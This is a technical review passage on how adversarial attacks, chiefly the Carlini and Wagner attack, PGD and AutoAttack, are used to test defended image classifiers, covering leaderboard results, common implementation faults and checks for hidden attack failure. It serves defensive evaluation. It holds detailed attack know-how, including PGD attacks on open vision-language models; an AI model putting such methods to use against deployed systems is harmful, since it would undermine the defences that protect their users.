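RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its maintainers argue that AutoAttack estimates robustness accurately in most cases, provided that they restrict which kinds of network can enter. They also accept results from adaptive attacks and list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each network. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones in July 2026. The table gives the most robust network in each category.

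| Dataset and permitted change | Accuracy on normal images | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

A change of 8/255, or eight grey levels, is about the same size as the 0.031 at which adversarial training kept 47% accuracy in 2018. The improvement to 75.28% is large, but the attacks still fool the best network on about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images it normally classifies correctly. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress has either slowed or moved elsewhere.

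Some of the lost accuracy on normal images comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of exactly the same design, the average loss was 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points, depending on the category.

These success rates for the attacker are very high by the standards of computer security. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini repeats a comparison from David Evans. Cryptographers who design a system to limit an attacker's chance of success to 2⁻¹²⁸ consider it broken if that chance rises to 2⁻¹²⁷, whereas a typical defence in machine learning aimed to limit it to about one half.

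### Does stopping the L2 attack stop the others?

Carlini and Wagner concluded in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that a defence that stops their L2 attack would also stop their L0 and L∞ attacks. If this were true in general, a tester could run the L2 attack alone.

Resistance to L2 perturbations guarantees only limited resistance under L0 and L∞. Changing k pixel values by at most 1 each produces an L2 distance of at most √k, so a network that resists every L2 perturbation up to length r also resists any change to r² values or fewer. At the leaderboard's L2 limit of 0.5, r² is 0.25, so the network might still fail when a single value changes by more than 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε produces an L2 distance of ε√3072. An L2 limit of 0.5 therefore guarantees safety under L∞ only up to an ε of 0.009, or 2.3 grey levels, well short of the leaderboard's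 L∞ limit of eight.

Experiments confirm that robustness to one distance may not extend to another, although most of them start from networks trained against L∞ changes. *SparseFool* (2018) reports that such training did not significantly improve robustness to changes in a few pixels, and Croce and Hein found the same. In tests by Carlini, Katz and colleagues on small MNIST networks, adversarial training against L∞ changes raised the attack's mean L∞ distortion over all 90 cases from 0.063 to 0.219, but raised its mean L1 distortion, the total size of the changes, only from 7.55 to 8.19. Minimising L1 tends to concentrate the perturbation in fewer pixels, so the trained network had become much more robust to changes spread across the image but hardly more robust to concentrated ones.

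Training against L2 changes is a fairer test of Carlini and Wagner's rule, and Croce and Hein's results partly support it. On MNIST, the networks trained against L2 changes and those trained against L0 changes best resisted their L0 attacks. The rule may therefore have held for the defences Carlini and Wagner knew, but it is not safe to assume that it holds for a new one.

Public benchmarks do little to reveal the problem. Scionis and colleagues point out that these benchmarks don't cover sparse changes, which alter only a few pixels, and warn that a network robust to changes spread across the image may be much weaker against sparse ones. Rankings also depend on how large a change is permitted. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the rankings.

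### How realistic is the attacker?

White-box attacks were a fair test of the broken defences, because their designers had argued that they were robust to such attacks. Defenders can reasonably reply that the practical risk is lower because real attackers rarely have white-box access, and the scarcity of real gradient-based attacks on intrusion detectors supports this. One of the defences compressed or rebuilt images, and its designers told Athalye and colleagues that it might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how it rebuilt them.

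Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep secrets such as the network's weights, but they think a convincing defence should still hold against an attacker who knows the network's design and training method and can submit inputs. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand attack iterations, because a network is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

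Another objection is that real attackers need not keep their changes small. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter can crop it, cover part of it or use a different image. In his 2022 essay, Carlini agreed and added that researchers had still not found good alternatives to the standard distances. He defended studying small changes because they are harder for the attacker, so an attack that succeeds with them should also succeed when larger changes are allowed.

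That argument supports the attack but does not reassure defenders. A network that resists every small change may still fail when someone rotates the image or replaces it, even if the network has a certificate or a high leaderboard score for small changes.

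## Checking a run for hidden failure

An attack may fail to find an adversarial example because the network is robust or because the attack was run badly. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, call this the critical issue in testing a defence. The problem is easier to miss with the Carlini and Wagner attack because it sets no limit on distortion. Even a poor run usually finds an adversarial example, but one with more distortion than necessary, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

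### Common faults

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The network returns probabilities instead of logits | The outputs for each image add up to 1 | Remove the softmax |
| Wrong pixel range | Invalid numbers, or failure at every c | Scale images to between 0 and 1, and do any further scaling inside the network |
| Targeted setting reversed | Success at the first iteration with almost no distortion | Correct the setting, and compare the final label with the correct one separately |
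| c fixed instead of searched | Some images fail, or distortion changes a lot with a different c | Search for c separately for each image |
| Too few iterations | The best distance is still falling at the end | Allow more iterations or raise the learning rate |
| Last image returned instead of the best | An earlier image in the run succeeded, but the returned one fails | Save the closest success |
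| Zero or noisy gradients | The gradient is exactly zero, or the loss jumps between nearly identical images | Use a smooth substitute for the faulty step, or average over many gradients |
| Success counted before rounding | The label changes back when the user reloads the saved image | Round, repair and test the saved file |

Some of these faults occur in published software. The attack in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* (2019) requires logits, but its documentation example uses a network that is only a softmax. By default, the attack also stops as soon as it has succeeded once on every image in the batch, without trying to shrink the perturbations.

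A user can turn off this early stop, but the search for c then goes wrong because the program counts every value of c after the first success as a success too. In the two-pixel example, where c has to be at least 0.08, the search would fail at 0.01, succeed at 0.1, and use its last three rounds to try 0.055, 0.0325 and 0.02125, which are all too small. The program also does not check the confidence κ when choosing which image to save, so an image that should be misclassified by a margin of 20 logits may have almost no margin.

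Reversing the targeted setting makes the attack immediately report a false success. A user who trusts the report will wrongly think the network is extremely fragile. A user who classifies the returned images again will find that nearly all of them keep their correct labels, and may wrongly conclude that the network is perfectly robust.

Default settings differ widely between implementations. Torchattacks, a library of attacks, uses one fixed c and 50 iterations. With Adam and the tanh substitution, 50 steps at its learning rate of 0.01 can move a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to about 0.73, but a pixel at 0.99 only to about 0.97. ARES tries four values of c with 200 iterations each, and Carlini's program tries nine with 10,000 each. If a paper reports only "default settings", the attack could have run for anywhere from 50 to 90,000 iterations.

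Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the versions of PGD in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even if it was no longer adversarial. When they repeated the original evaluations of two defences, this error hid successful attacks on 23% of images for one defence and 33% for the other. Carlini's program avoids this problem because it saves the successful image closest to the original.

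### Unlimited distortion and more iterations

Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack with unlimited distortion should succeed on every image, because it could turn the image into one from another class. So if the Carlini and Wagner attack finds no result for even one image, the run may have a fault. This test catches faults that leave the search stuck, such as a zero gradient or a c that is too small.

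A run can fail by returning perturbations that are too long. Ordinary images give a rough upper limit on their length. On MNIST, the median L2 distance between a digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. If the network labels ordinary digits correctly, a median distortion above 9 must be too large.

Pintor and colleagues attacked six recent defences with no limit on perturbation size, using ten images for each. The attacks failed on at least two images for every defence, and on all ten for one. The researchers concluded that the published robustness results were unreliable. That conclusion may be too strong for results at a small perturbation size, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search well close to it.

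For fixed-budget attacks, Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking that the success rate never falls as the permitted perturbation grows. DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, failed this check. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) noted that the platform's attacker was less likely to succeed on MNIST with changes of up to 0.6 per pixel than with changes of up to 0.2. The check is useless for a minimum-norm attack, because a tester calculates the success rate at each limit by counting the results within that distance, and this count can't fall as the limit rises.

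Doubling the number of iterations should leave the results nearly unchanged. For the Carlini and Wagner attack, the mean distortion is the number to compare, since the success rate may already be 100%. In one evaluation that Pintor and colleagues repeated, a defence's accuracy fell from 48% to 0% when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of 10. They also propose an automatic check that flags a run if at least 1% of the total fall in the loss comes in the last ten iterations.

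An attack with a gradient of zero passes both of these checks, because it makes no progress no matter how long it runs. A stable result is therefore reassuring only if the attack also succeeds.

### Comparing with weaker attacks

For each image, the Carlini and Wagner attack should find an adversarial example at least as close to the original as any found by random noise, a one-step attack or transfer from another network. If one of these weaker attacks finds a closer example, the tester knows that the Carlini and Wagner attack missed it.

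An attack that beats random noise may still perform badly. For a linear classifier on 784-pixel images, ignoring the box constraint, the best of 10,000 random directions would typically reach the boundary at about seven times the shortest distance, so an attack could return perturbations five times too long and still beat the noise. But if random noise finds smaller perturbations than the attack does, something is seriously wrong. Foolbox includes attacks that sample noise repeatedly at a fixed L2 or L∞ size, so the test takes little work.

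If the fast gradient sign method succeeds where a long iterative attack fails, the gradient at the original image is useful, and the long attack's settings are probably at fault. If all gradient attacks fail but random noise or adversarial examples transferred from another model succeed, the defence is probably hiding the gradient.

Gradient-free attacks provide a similar test. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model tested except Laplace RFC, which showed signs of gradient masking. This comparison can miss masking in networks that make random choices, because the randomness can make gradient-free attacks fail too.

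Comparing only average success rates can hide an attack's failures on individual images. Suppose a direct attack fools the classifier on 60 of 100 images within a given distance, and a transfer attack fools it on 30. If the direct attack missed 10 of those 30, at least 70 images are vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each image instead of the best attack overall.

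Changing the loss can also expose a failure, even if the original loss used logits. On a detector that Pintor and colleagues tested, an attack with a loss based on ratios of logit differences left accuracy at 68%, while the same attack with cross-entropy reduced it to 3%.

### Testing the gradient

Pintor and colleagues check whether the gradient is zero, and test for noise by sampling 100 points within 0.001 of an image. If the loss at these points differs from the loss at the image by at least 10% on average, they treat the gradient as unreliable. The average difference was at least 40% for the two noisy defences and about 3% or less for the other networks, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. The zero-gradient test flagged a distilled network, whose accuracy was 95% under the original attack and 1% once the attack used logits.

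A gradient can also be wrong without being zero or noisy. One can test for this by moving the image slightly in some direction, measuring how fast the loss changes, and comparing this with the slope the gradient predicts. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes an image-filtering defence, reports a median gradient length of 1.67 and typical mismatches between 0.001 and 0.01 in random directions.

If these are absolute differences, they are weak evidence. In a 224 × 224 colour image, a gradient of length 1.67 typically gives a slope of only about 0.004 in a random direction, so the mismatch could be as large as the slope. Moving along the gradient would be a better test, because the measured slope should then be close to 1.67.

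The review *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that no single procedure yet detects every kind of gradient masking. Researchers have also found incorrect gradients in defences that clean images with diffusion models, a type of image generator, according to the review.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues test an attack on a network they know is vulnerable. They keep every layer of the defended network except the last, so most of what might obstruct the attack remains. They sample points around one image, some well inside the permitted distance and others exactly at it. They then train a new last layer to give the two groups different labels.

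Every point in the outer group is now an adversarial example for the original image. An attack that can't find one is too weak to show that the real defence works. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random points, using about as many queries as the attack, to check that the task isn't too easy.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. A failed test means only that the evaluation is unreliable, and the defence might still be robust. The test works for the Carlini and Wagner attack if the tester checks that the adversarial example it returns is no farther from the original input than the planted one.

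For detectors, the test also has an inverted version, in which the attack has to find an image that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector could pass the ordinary version but would probably fail this one.

### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester runs the untargeted L2 attack on a defended CIFAR-10 network, using 100 images. The program tries five values of c, from 0.01 to 100. The network labels 90 images correctly before the attack and 90 afterwards.

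Suppose a tester runs the attack and the classifier's accuracy is still 90%. The attack has no distortion limit, so accuracy should have fallen to zero. Doubling the iterations leaves accuracy at 90%, but a single fast gradient sign step of eight grey levels reduces it to 12%. This shows that the gradient is useful, so the fault must be in how the attack is set up.

The tester then examines one image. Its correct label leads by 5 logits at the start and by 4.97 after the round with c = 100. The attack has hardly changed the image, which suggests that c is too small. The program tries three more values of c, and the attack succeeds at c = 100,000. Further search puts the smallest c that works at about 17,000. The program reports an L2 distance of 204.

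That distance is impossible for pixels between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so two images can be at most √3072, or about 55, apart. The network takes pixels from 0 to 255, and the program has been measuring distance in those units. The larger units multiply the squared distance by 255², or 65,025, and c has to grow by the same factor.

The tester moves the scaling inside the network, so the attack works on pixels from 0 to 1. The threshold for c drops to about 0.26, within the original search range, and the distance becomes 0.8. The attack now succeeds on every image. The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark avoids this problem by adjusting the squared distance for the pixel range.

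### When the fault is in the defence's code

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, similarly diagnosed Sabre, a published defence that processes images before classifying them. Its reported accuracy was about 93% with changes of up to 0.5 per pixel, which are enough to turn any image solid grey. An attack with 100 steps did worse than one with a single step. On a speech dataset, some attacks raised accuracy from 84% to over 95%.

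The cause was that the evaluation code replaced the gradient of the processing step with a rough substitute. Such substitutes are meant for steps with missing gradients, but this step already had a usable one. Removing the substitute took a one-line change, and a longer attack then reduced accuracy to 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Sabre's developers released three more versions, and Carlini broke each on CIFAR-10 with another one-line change. One version had a rounding function that sloped slightly downwards between upward jumps, so its gradient pointed away from adversarial examples. A slope test with very small steps would have missed this, because the slope between jumps really was negative. Another version had a gradient of zero. In the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, and reversing the direction of its steps reduced accuracy to 4%.

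### Different versions of the same attack

*AttackBench* covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six libraries and the original researchers' code. It reports five programming errors but describes only three. The original version of the BB attack crashes if some of its starting images don't fool the network, Torchattacks' DeepFool can crash on certain labels, and Foolbox's L0 version of the FMN attack can crash while enforcing its constraints. None of the three is in the Carlini and Wagner attack. A user would notice a crash, but an attack that runs normally and returns poor results is harder to detect.

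The table compares five versions of the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack on CIFAR-10, with at most 2,000 queries per image. A score of 100 would mean that, on every image, the attack matched the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. The success rate, in brackets, counts successes at any level of distortion.

| Version | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Defence with noisy gradients |
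|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 (100%) | 94.4 (99.9%) | 79.0 (94.8%) |
| Foolbox | 95.8 (100%) | 94.4 (100%) | 67.3 (99.3%) |
| CleverHans | 95.5 (100%) | 95.5 (99.2%) | 61.2 (59.8%) |
| ART | 84.8 (99.5%) | 68.8 (61.2%) | 58.0 (36.9%) |
| Torchattacks | 65.3 (100%) | 84.4 (72.9%) | 69.3 (51.4%) |

On the ordinary network, AdvLib, Foolbox and CleverHans succeed on every image with perturbations of almost equal length. Torchattacks also succeeds on every image, but its perturbations are longer, probably because it uses a fixed c. On the adversarially trained network, ART and Torchattacks find no adversarial example for more than a quarter of the images, so they fail the test of unlimited distortion.

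ART's lower scores may be partly due to the query limit. *AttackBench* notes that some implementations compute the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. On the ordinary network, ART averaged 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes, while AdvLib averaged 999 of each. ART therefore had fewer steps to improve its images before reaching the limit.

A good score for one distance doesn't guarantee a good score for another. On a different adversarially trained network, AdvLib's L∞ version of the attack succeeded on every image but scored only 0.6 out of 100, while ART's scored 61.7. AdvLib's perturbations were so much larger than necessary that its perfect success rate was almost no evidence that the attack had worked well.

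These scores may also overstate how well the software performs when used directly. *AttackBench* records the best image the attack produces during each run, even if the program returns a worse one.

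## How close the attack comes to the smallest change, and which attack to use now

An attack's result is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, and for most networks nobody knows how far it is above the true minimum. For very small networks, a program can find the minimum exactly, and researchers have compared the Carlini and Wagner attack's results with that minimum under three distance metrics.

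### Proven minima for L∞ and L1

Carlini and colleagues made the comparison for L∞ and L1 in their Reluplex study of adversarial training, using the same two MNIST networks, each with about 20,000 weights, and the same 90 pairs of digit and target. They adapted the attack to each distance, then used Reluplex to search for adversarial examples closer than those the attack had found. If the attack had found one at a distance of 0.042, Reluplex could first check whether another existed within 0.021. Six such halvings of the search range locate the minimum to within 0.001.

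Reluplex often ran out of time, so the table covers only the cases that finished. L1 was harder because it adds a ReLU unit for each of the 784 pixels and because the search starts from a larger distance.

| Network and distance | Cases finished | Attack's mean | Proven minimum, mean | Average gap per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
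| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The 34.9% figure comes from only six cases, which are too few to support it, and Carlini and colleagues disregard it. In the last row, the average gap is 6.3% although the two means differ by only about 1%, so the large percentage gaps must have occurred mostly where the adversarial example was close to the original.

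In many cases the attack did much worse than its average. The true minimum in these cases was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, so the attack had changed the image 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as necessary. These misses also tended to cluster. For one digit, a 9, the minima on the adversarially trained network were 21% to 47% below the attack's L∞ results, depending on the target.

Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. In the most extreme cases, it had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example. When they started by moving the image slightly towards the example that Reluplex had found, gradient descent reached it. Random first steps helped little. In the August 2016 preprint, random restarts shortened L2 perturbations by 12% on average. The two results seem to conflict, but the distances and networks were different, and the random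 steps may have been too.

An error of this kind matters less in a comparison of two networks if it affects both equally. Among the 35 L∞ cases that finished on both networks, the attack's mean distortion was 4.3 times as large on the adversarially trained network as on the ordinary one, close to the proven factor of 4.2. A tester using only the attack would have reached the right conclusion about the defence, though not necessarily about any single image.

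### Proven minima for L2

Most people use the L2 attack, which was not tested with Reluplex. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, compared its results with exact L2 minima on the first 50 MNIST test images. They computed the minima by mixed-integer programming, which treats each ReLU unit as either on or off and searches the combinations. This computation took more than 1,000 seconds per image, even though their networks had only 50 and 65 hidden units.

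The table shows how far each attack's perturbations exceeded the minimum on average, with the worst image in brackets.

| | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.7% (45%) | 6.9% (45%) |
| L-BFGS | 27.5% (129%) | 1.8% (35%) |
| DeepFool | 12.3% (61%) | 14.3% (60%) |

As with L∞ and L1, the average gap is small, but a few gaps are large. On the network with one hidden layer, the Carlini and Wagner attack came close to the minimum for about 70% of the images. L-BFGS, the attack it was meant to replace, did better on the other network. That result may be due to chance, since the test used only 50 images and two tiny networks, but it is a reason not to assume that the newer attack always finds the smaller perturbation.

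Croce and Hein's attack found the exact minimum for every image on both networks. It relies on a ReLU network being linear within each of a huge number of regions. Inside one region, finding the nearest adversarial example is a quadratic program, a standard problem that software can solve exactly. The attack starts from DeepFool's result and samples up to 1,531 regions near the best examples found so far.

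They also compared the two attacks on 18 larger networks, for which they could not compute exact minima. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack in its untargeted form with 10,000 iterations and a starting c of 0.001. On 16 of the networks, its perturbations were longer on average than those from Croce and Hein's attack, by 1.3% to 9.0%, with the largest gaps on CIFAR-10. In its worst single result, on a network that classified traffic signs, its perturbation was five times as long as the one Croce and Hein's attack found. But on one MNIST image, Croce and Hein's attack found a perturbation 3.7 times as long as Carlini and Wagner's.

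On the deepest adversarially trained MNIST network, the Carlini and Wagner attack found no adversarial example for 61 of 500 images. An attack with no distortion limit should always succeed, so the search failed on those images. Some of the long perturbations may also come from the untargeted loss, which can lead the attack to a wrong class other than the nearest one.

### Adjusting the distance during the run

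A long search does not prevent these misses. Much of the attack's computation comes from restarting for each new value of c. With 20 values and 10,000 iterations each, as in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions, one image can take 400,000 queries. Later attacks avoid most of this computation by controlling the distance directly.

PGD, the fixed-budget attack from adversarial training, keeps the perturbation within its budget in the simplest way. Whenever a step takes the perturbation outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted one. PGD has no constant c to choose, but estimating the smallest perturbation takes several runs with different budgets.

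*AttackBench* does this with ten runs that share 2,000 queries. For L2, it starts with a budget of 1, halves it after a success or doubles it after a failure, and switches to binary search once it has had both. In the two-pixel image from the section on the optimisation problem, the shortest perturbation has length 0.2, so a perfect attack would succeed at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and fail at 0.125. The remaining six runs would lower the smallest successful budget to 0.2012, less than 1% above the minimum.

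DDN (decoupled direction and norm) and FMN (fast minimum-norm) change the budget within a single run. The gradient determines the direction of each step, and the attack sets the perturbation's permitted length separately. Suppose an attack on the two-pixel image starts with a length of 0.3, shortens it by 10% after each success and lengthens it by 10% after each failure. It would succeed at 0.3, 0.27, 0.243 and 0.219, fail at 0.197, and succeed again at 0.217. If the adjustments get smaller over time, the length settles near 0.2. After a success, FMN also shrinks the permitted length towards that of the shortest successful perturbation so far.

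A good starting length saves further queries. Scionis and colleagues turned APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, into a minimum-norm attack called APGDmin, which estimates the distance to the boundary from the first gradient. On the two-pixel image, the gap is 1 and the gradient is (3, 4), so dividing the gap by the gradient's length gives an L2 estimate of 1/5, which is exact. For L∞, the attack divides by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which gives 1/7. A deep network isn't linear, so the estimate is only a starting point, and the attack corrects it in the same way as FMN.

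*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* proposes ALMA, an attack that keeps a penalty but adapts its weight during the run instead of restarting for each new c.

Controlling the length has another advantage. The c that Carlini and Wagner's attack needs depends on the scale of the logits, but an attack that uses only the gradient's direction takes the same steps at any scale.

### Results with 2,000 queries

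*AttackBench* compares these attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the L2 scores, which measure how close each attack comes to the best result of any tested attack, not to a proven minimum. A score of 100 matches that best result. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the table uses the AdvLib version, which had the highest mean score of the five tested.

| Network | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | APGD | FMN | ALMA |
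|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| Certified defence | 58.2 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 85.2 | 82.8 |
| Adversarial training meant to cover unseen attacks | 81.3 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 93.7 | 62.5 |
| Defence with noisy gradients | 79.0 | 83.2 | 92.8 | 81.2 | 37.6 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 94.4 | 96.6 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 98.4 |
| Mean | 81.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 90.8 | 76.0 |

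Carlini and Wagner's attack is only two or three points behind on the ordinary network. It is much further behind on some defended networks, the ones researchers most want to test. On the certified network, it found no adversarial example for 12% of the images.

Other implementations of the attack did worse. Foolbox averaged 78.6, CleverHans 78.3, ART 69.4 and Torchattacks 64.8. The choice of software can therefore matter more than the choice between the Carlini and Wagner attack and a newer one.

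*AttackBench* tested the attack with far less computation than its inventors intended. It had to cut the attack's iterations to fit both the search for c and the attack itself into 2,000 queries, half a percent of the intended 400,000. With a longer run, the attack would probably recover some of the difference, but DDN and FMN do well without one.

ALMA had the highest score of the five on two networks and the lowest on two others. A tester who tried it only on an ordinary network would choose ALMA over DDN and then overestimate the robustness of the defence with noisy gradients.

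The L∞ version of the Carlini and Wagner attack was among the five worst L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, with a mean score of 62.5, while a targeted version of APGD scored 97.6. It was also slow, probably in part because it repeats its optimisation for each new threshold. *AttackBench* did not test the L0 version.

*AttackBench* also looks for what the best attacks have in common. Nearly all of them rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the size of the step, and all the first-ranked attacks reduce their step size as they run. Few of the best attacks use Adam, whereas Carlini and Wagner's program uses it with a fixed learning rate. This comparison can't establish that either choice causes the difference in performance, because the attacks differ in many other ways.

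### AutoAttack and the 2026 ensembles

No single attack had a perfect score, so testers often run several and keep the best result for each image. AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses for its leaderboard, runs four attacks in sequence, with a fixed limit on how much each image can change. Two are versions of APGD with different losses. The third, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), searches for a nearby decision boundary, and the fourth, Square, uses random search without gradients.

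In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used about 200 queries per image on networks with almost no robust accuracy and about 7,000 on the most robust ones. This would make sense if it stops working on an image once an attack succeeds.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from seven minimum-norm attacks: DDN, FMN, ALMA, σ-zero, APGDmin, PDGD, and PDPGD. They did not include Carlini and Wagner's attack. An algorithm divided the queries among the attacks, using results on 17 defended networks, and they tested the resulting ensembles on 13 others.

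The L2 ensemble splits its 4,000 queries among ALMA (1,000), PDGD and its restarts (1,400), and APGDmin (1,600). It leaves out DDN, which has the joint highest mean in the table above. The algorithm favors attacks that find what the others miss, so it can choose an erratic attack such as ALMA over one that is strong everywhere but redundant.

That ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 new networks, measured over the whole range of perturbation sizes. For L1, it did so on 8 of 13 with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. For L∞, it did so on 10 of 13 with 12,000 queries.

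AutoAttack was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it works at one perturbation size at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten sizes and drew straight lines between the results. Where the true curve falls below those lines, they make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

A comparison at the single perturbation size that AutoAttack normally uses avoids the problem. At that size, the L2 ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks, even with 4,000 queries. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the 4,000-query ensemble and 15.5% under the 12,000-query ensemble. For L∞, AutoAttack remained slightly ahead. It beat the largest ensemble by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and that ensemble matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 networks.

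Minimum-norm attacks have the advantage that one set of results gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation size. This is useful because the ranking of two defences can change with the size, as Scionis and colleagues show with two CIFAR-10 defences. At the usual L2 limit of 0.5, AutoAttack left the first with a robust accuracy of 71.1% and the second with 58.9%, but the second was more robust at larger limits.

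A tester can also use the curve to stop early, because more queries can only lower it. If a new defence already does worse after 4,000 queries than an established one did after 12,000, the remaining 8,000 can't change which ranks higher.

All the attacks in the new ensembles need gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them unreliable against defences that hide gradients or include non-differentiable steps. AutoAttack is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem because it includes Square, which doesn't use gradients, but neither AutoAttack nor the new ensembles replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

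### What became of the logit margin loss

Later attacks have kept Carlini and Wagner's penalty more than their search for c. *AttackBench* reports that most current attacks use one of three losses: cross-entropy, the difference between two logits, or a rescaled version of that difference. σ-zero uses Carlini and Wagner's logit difference almost unchanged.

The rescaled version, the difference of logits ratio, comes from AutoAttack. In its untargeted form, the attack lowers

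(Z(s) − Z(other)) / (Z(first) − Z(third))

where s is the correct label, Z(other) is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and Z(first) and Z(third) are the highest and third-highest logits of all. For the toy image with logits of 2.1, 1.2 and 0, the ratio is 0.9/2.1, or 0.43. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at 0.43. A defender therefore can't disrupt the loss just by enlarging the logits, as defensive distillation did to cross-entropy. The formula needs at least three classes. The 2025 loss from Yu and colleagues rescales the logits too.

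No single loss scored best in every test. On ImageNet, *AttackBench* tested two implementations of APGD. The one that used the ratio scored 95.9 for L2 and 97 for L∞, while the original, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2 and 39.1. On most of the CIFAR-10 networks, the two had similar scores, and the original had the higher L2 score on four of the five. Some other difference between the implementations may explain part of the ImageNet gap.

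Cross-entropy is also less of a problem in APGD than in Carlini and Wagner's attack, because it keeps pushing after the label has changed but can't make the perturbation longer than the limit. The L2, L1 and L∞ ensembles of Scionis and colleagues all include APGDmin with both losses, which is sensible when nobody knows in advance which loss will work better on a new network.

### Was the attack too complicated?

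In 2022 Carlini judged PGD to be "simpler, and as a result, better", and wrote that he and Wagner should have done the same. He had put a lot of work into getting the best possible performance from their attack, and recalled that Adam, the 10,000 iterations, the search for c and the tanh substitution had each improved the results by something like 5%. These choices also made the attack slow and hard to understand.

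Carlini and Wagner also tested clipping the image after each step, a method they called projected gradient descent. On MNIST, it did about as well as the tanh substitution.

The comparisons with proven minima mostly support Carlini's view. A gain of 5% is about the size of the attack's average error, and none of the refinements prevents the occasional error of 40% or more. A simple attack is also easier to debug and to adapt to a new defence, which matters more for testing defences than finding a slightly smaller perturbation. His view applies less well to measuring the smallest change, because ordinary PGD doesn't measure it and the attacks that now do so efficiently aren't simple either.

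He was more satisfied with the paper's main message, that researchers should test networks with attacks based on gradient descent. At the time, many attacks relied on special rules for choosing which pixels to change. DDN, FMN, ALMA, σ-zero and APGD all use gradients.

### Recent uses

Researchers still use the L2 attack as one of several standard tests. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, ran it alongside PGD and AutoAttack. They studied differential attention, a modified form of the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer network gives each part of its input. Differential attention computes two sets of weights and subtracts a multiple of one from the other to cancel out irrelevant detail. The subtraction can also make the network more sensitive to small changes in the input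 if the two sets respond in opposite directions.

Researchers trained image classifiers with 1 to 12 layers of differential attention. With L∞ changes of one grey level, PGD and AutoAttack succeeded less often on the deeper networks. With changes of four grey levels, both attacks succeeded on nearly all images at any depth. The Carlini and Wagner attack showed that depth still made the networks harder to fool, because deeper networks needed larger L2 perturbations before every attack succeeded.

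For models that answer questions about images, researchers may prefer PGD. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used it to attack two older open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama was less accurate on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially with larger perturbations. PGD's fixed perturbation budget suits such tests because the models write their answers and accuracy is the natural measure. A minimum-norm attack would first need a definition of when a written answer counts as wrong.

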